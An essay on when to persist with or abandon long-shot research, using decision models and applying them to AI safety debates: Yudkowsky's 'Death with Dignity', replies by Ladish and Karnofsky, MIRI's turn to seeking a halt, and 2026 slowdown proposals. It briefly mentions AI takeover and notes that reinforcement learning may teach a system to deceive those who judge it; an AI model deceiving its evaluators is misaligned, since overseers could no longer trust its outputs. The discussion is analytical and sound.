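In the table, people become less confident that the problem is solvable, yet the next doubling of effort becomes more likely to succeed. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain this pattern with a desk. An assistant puts letters in one of eight drawers 80% of the time, with each drawer equally likely, and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. If L₀ is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched, then

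chance that it is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀).

Before the search, the chance of eventually finding the object is 80%, and the chance of finding it in the next drawer is 10%. After four empty drawers, these chances are 67% and 17%, and after seven they are both 33%. Someone who becomes less hopeful about the search but more reluctant to abandon it may therefore be right on both counts.

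The desk also shows why it can be a mistake to look only one step ahead. Suppose opening a drawer costs 12% of what the letter is worth. The first drawer isn't worth opening by itself, since it has only a 10% chance of containing the letter. But a person prepared to search the whole desk has an 80% chance of finding the letter and opens 5.2 drawers on average, at a cost of about 62% of the letter's value. The search is therefore worthwhile, and each empty drawer strengthens the case for continuing.

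When a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort is like opening another drawer in a search, except that each drawer takes twice as much work to open as the last. The chance of success per researcher-year therefore falls steeply, even though the chance per doubling rises.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) studies a search in which the costs keep rising, using malaria as an example. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out how the parasite spreads between people. Testing soil was cheap, while dissecting mosquitoes was expensive. When the soil tests failed, researchers had more reason to suspect that they couldn't detect the parasite at all. But if they could detect it, it was now more likely to be in one of the places they hadn't looked.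 Ronald Ross found the parasite in mosquitoes in 1897.

In Benkert and Letina's model, a researcher has many possible projects, at most one of which can succeed. She tries the cheapest first, and the cost of the remaining ones grows without limit. Benkert and Letina prove that if she has good reason to start, she should never stop completely until she succeeds, so she will go on for ever if no project can succeed. But she should do less each year, which keeps the total cost under control. They conclude that persistence that looks stubborn from outside may be a sensible response to failure.

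The case for continuing after repeated failures depends on each failure eliminating an option and making the remaining ones more promising. When researchers keep trying a single approach that either works or doesn't, which economists describe with a bandit model, each failure makes that approach less promising without making any other more promising. They should then give it up after a limited time. So a researcher who wants to continue after ten failures should be able to say what those failures ruled out.

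### When to stop

Neither continuing nor stopping will recover the money and years already spent, so these sunk costs shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose a project has cost $90 million, and another $10 million would give it a 50% chance of producing something worth $30 million. The next $10 million has an expected return of $15 million, so the funder should pay, even though the project as a whole will certainly lose money. If the chance were 20%, the expected return would be $6 million, less than the $10 million needed, and the funder should stop.

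Unlike the money already spent, what people learned or built with it still matters to the decision. Trained staff, working equipment and a list of dead ends can all increase how much the next year's work adds to the chance of success, so they should count for whatever they will contribute from now on.

A programme should continue as long as there is some further amount of work for which the added chance of success, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds the value of the best other use of that effort. The level of confidence at which to quit therefore varies with the stakes. In the 50% problem, suppose that a solution would be worth 200 times as much as ten researcher-years could achieve elsewhere. Ten more researcher-years must then add at least 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. They do so until the team has spent about 180 researcher-years in total. The team should then leave, even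 though it should still think there is a 37% chance that the problem is solvable. If the solution were worth 2,000 times as much, the team should continue to about 2,400 researcher-years, by which time that chance would be 17%.

The odds matter even less for someone who can always look for another project. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) model a firm in that position in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*. They explain in *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the best time to give up hardly depends on a project's probability of success if that probability is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly the firm finds new projects and how quickly good ones succeed.

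A simplified version shows why. Suppose a researcher works on one project at a time and wants as many successes as possible over the long run. A proportion p of projects are sound, and a sound one takes s years to succeed on average, with the same chance of success in every month. Finding a new project takes f years on average. The longest she should spend on any one project, T, then satisfies

e^(T/s) − 1 − T/s = (f/s) / (1 − p).

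The probability p appears only in 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any long shot. With s at two years and f at one year, the results are:

| Chance that a project is sound | Time to try before moving on | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 years | 470 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 46 years |
| 30% | 2.0 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 4.2 years | 3.8 years |

If she could find a new project in a month instead of a year, she should give each 10% project only about seven months. A researcher whose projects have a 1% chance should stay with each for almost as long as if they had a 30% chance. But she would have only one success every 470 years (last column), so she should ask whether to be in that line of work at all.

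McCardle and colleagues suggest setting an "alarm clock", a date for ending a search that might otherwise drag on. Benkert and Letina object that an outsider with an alarm clock may stop a search that is still worthwhile. Setting a date for a review avoids much of this disagreement, because reviewers can cut the budget instead of ending the search. Long reports in *For Project Managers Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* that people are more likely to abandon a project promptly if its value has dropped when they review it, though more frequent reviews don't guarantee better results.

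### Death with dignity

These rules are harder to follow when a single failure would leave no chance to try again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent years trying to work out how to stop AI systems that are smarter than people from destroying humanity. It began a new research push in 2017, but by December 2020 its leaders thought the push had "largely failed".

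On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually known as "Death with Dignity", saying that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and would not survive. He had been making the same argument for months, though some readers took the essay for a joke because of its date. He thought people might see no point in trying, because doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero still leaves it close to zero. He proposed that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log odds of survival.

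In these units, an effort that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, though the second adds over 160 times as much expected value. This doesn't matter when people choose between plans against the same danger at the same moment, because the plan that raises the probability more also raises the log odds more. But log odds mislead when they compare different causes or decide how hard to work now and later. Yudkowsky allowed for this himself, writing that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where a given shift in log odds adds most to the probability, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

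Most of the essay warns against plans that rest on convenient assumptions. Someone can take an assumption for granted when comparing plans that all need it, because its probability lowers the added chance of each by the same factor. It is a mistake to do so when other plans don't need it, though someone with a clever scheme may argue that everybody should act as if it will work because they are all dead anyway if it doesn't. Suppose one plan would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, but only if an assumption with a 5% chance of being true holds, while another would add two points regardless. The first is worth one point, half as much as the second, but anyone who takes the assumption for granted will think it is worth ten times as much.

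Yudkowsky's main practical objection is that people rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another discouraging fact, they assume it away too. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, a plan that needs three of them has a 0.8% chance, and one that needs five has about a 0.03% chance. He thought if humanity survived, it would be because something unexpected went well and some people had stayed realistic enough to make use of it.

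### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted most of this but disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he pointed out that people associate dying with dignity with terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can't win by limiting her losses, so she has to work out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and play as if one of them is coming. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy with a mindset that would suit more people, though he wasn't sure it would suit everyone.

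He also warned against simply betting on an unlikely scheme. He said that someone who doesn't know of any outs should look for some, and in the comments he said he didn't know of any himself. But he thought a plan for survival would probably need several things to go right, and that it was reasonable to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely.

Several commenters thought the comparison with a card game was dangerous. A *Magic* player knows every card in her deck, so she can list her outs and safely ignore everything else, but nobody has such a list for AI. A person who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed, or sacrifice a great deal for one that was never real. One commenter added that if one of the outs is that things go less badly than expected, ordinary sensible play is usually better than a gamble. Another imagined a hundred people playing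 to their outs and undermining each other's efforts.

The commenters are right about how to act, though Ladish may be right about motivation. He said a leading alignment researcher had lost some enthusiasm after hearing Yudkowsky say so often that every plan would fail. If few people look for good plans, that is a loss too, but we can't tell from one researcher's experience how large it is.

### Success without dignity

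Holden Karnofsky rejected the premise in a reply titled "Success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He thought aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be extremely hard or quite easy, and that nobody knew which. Companies could train some AI systems to look for signs of danger in others, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and learn to read a model's internal states. If these imperfect measures worked for a while, the resulting systems could help with the harder problems.

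He wrote that most successful human projects look like a mess from close up, and that a bed net with holes in it may still keep someone from getting malaria. He thought each of the main arguments for near-certain doom was plausible but less than 50% likely. He also suspected that some people liked to believe only a brilliant idea could save humanity because they enjoyed looking for brilliant ideas more than dealing with regulators and the press.

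The value of work on AI safety depends heavily on which estimate is right. If a year's work raises the log odds of survival by the same small amount in both cases, it adds about 90 times as much to the chance of survival when that chance starts at 10%, Karnofsky's lowest figure, as when it starts at one in a thousand.

Part of his case is weaker now. He was reassured that developers trained their models mostly on human text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and may teach it to deceive the people who judge them. He guessed that this would get worse, and developers have since used far more reinforcement learning. But his argument only requires enough uncertainty to leave the outcome open, even if AI is unlikely to turn out safe. In his essay, Yudkowsky asserts that the outcome is nearly settled more than he argues for it.

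### From one long shot to another

MIRI gave up its main long shot in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The institute's top aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. He thought that efforts to reach one would very probably fail too, but that every other plan the institute knew of was even less likely to succeed.

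The institute had become more pessimistic about technical research, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than the institute expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's site for a week, and at a Senate forum, the majority leader asked those present for their probability of doom.

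MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons. The next month, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the goal as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. If governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later.

This was a larger change of direction than most, but not the institute's first. Its founders originally wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They reversed course around 2003, when Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong. The institute also kept some of its old work going. In December 2024, a member of its communications team said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In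 Benkert and Letina's model, it is also best to scale back a search, rather than end it, when the remaining options have become expensive.

Bourgon compared the plans by how likely each was to succeed, but an organisation choosing between two long shots should compare how much its own work would add to each. One member of staff, who thought that the institute's strength was research, dissented on roughly these grounds and wanted it to concentrate on technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards, and on persuading decision-makers in AI companies. A reader feared that the institute would fail in politics and discourage people from doing research. If the institute was much better at research than at lobbying, it might have added more to the less likely plan.

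On the other side, the two plans were partly complementary. A halt would give alignment researchers more time, so a campaign that slightly raised the chance of one would also make everyone's research more valuable. And three years without enough progress was the kind of failure that justifies a large revision, because the institute's researchers had chosen the approach, knew what they had hoped to achieve by then and judged for themselves that they hadn't achieved it.

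### Desperate plans and reasonable quitting

People who think they are almost certain to fail may conclude that they have nothing to lose. Suppose they put the chance of survival at 1%, and a drastic scheme has a 2% chance of saving humanity but would end any other chance of survival. By their estimate, the scheme doubles the chance of survival. But if the true chance without the scheme is 20%, the scheme cuts it to 2%.

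Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her average estimate is 2.9%, so she should reject the scheme, even though it would probably help if the chance really is 1%. Few people have good grounds to be surer of failure than she is. The calculation also leaves out the people the scheme might hurt and the trust that everyone else working on the problem would lose.

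Yudkowsky, Ladish and their critics all oppose reckless plans. A commenter on Ladish's essay noted that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a slogan could do more harm than good if it persuaded just a few readers that dangerous measures were necessary. Ladish replied that people drawn to such plans tend to carry them out badly, and cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but the cult still killed people.

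Another objection is that many people would be right to quit. Suppose another year of someone's work would lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. If she values all 8 billion lives equally, that reduction is worth 800 lives. But if she cares only about herself and ten people close to her, and the eleven of them have 50 years left to live on average, it is worth about half an hour of life. By her own standards, she would do better to spend the year with them. Even if her work lowered the risk by one in 10,000, it would be worth about 20 days, much less than the year it takes.

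This isn't irrational, and she can leave without convincing herself that the cause is hopeless. People with more impartial values may also limit how much of their lives they give to the cause. Avoiding exhaustion is another reason to set limits, because someone who burns out this year can't help in a later year when the prospects are better.

### How the prospects of a slowdown changed in 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that even if the leading AI companies held back, another company would build the dangerous system about a year later. Four years later, the heads of several of those leading companies were asking for a slowdown.

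Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag. There was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk supported the idea.

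Governments were less enthusiastic about the proposal. President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Meanwhile, development accelerated. The evaluation group METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

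On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He asked Congress for a law with mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and power to block models whose safety measures haven't kept up with their abilities. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, to be raised as safety methods improve. A few days earlier, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress for this purpose by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

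MIRI wants more than a slowdown. Duleba had written that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent disaster. If she is right, a slowdown helps only by making a shutdown easier later. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he believes it can be safe (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and is not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that good management may be enough for today's systems, but that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate for superintelligence.

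Some critics also question how much has changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Other critics have long accused the company of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

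The fear that China would overtake the United States if American AI development slowed may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If that is correct, the United States could start a slowdown without an agreement with China, which removes one of the conditions that made a slowdown seem so unlikely. A worldwide halt would still need China to agree.

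Better prospects don't automatically make a campaign more worthwhile to join. Suppose the events of 2026 raised the chance of an effective international agreement from 1% to 5%. If the same work still shifted the log odds by the same amount, it would add almost five times as much to the chance of success. But if ten times as many people now work on the problem, and each proportional increase in effort has the same effect on the log odds as before, a newcomer adds only about half as much as she would have earlier. People already in place, with contacts and proposals ready, gain the most influence, so a group with a failing plan has a reason to shrink instead of disbanding.

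In early December 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law, and senators were calling for action, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Campaigners for a halt could now set dates by which they expect Congress to pass a binding law, outside evaluators to confirm that a company has delayed a model, or Washington and Beijing to begin negotiating limits. If the dates pass without any of this happening, they will have much better evidence about their plan than they would get from a few more years of trying.
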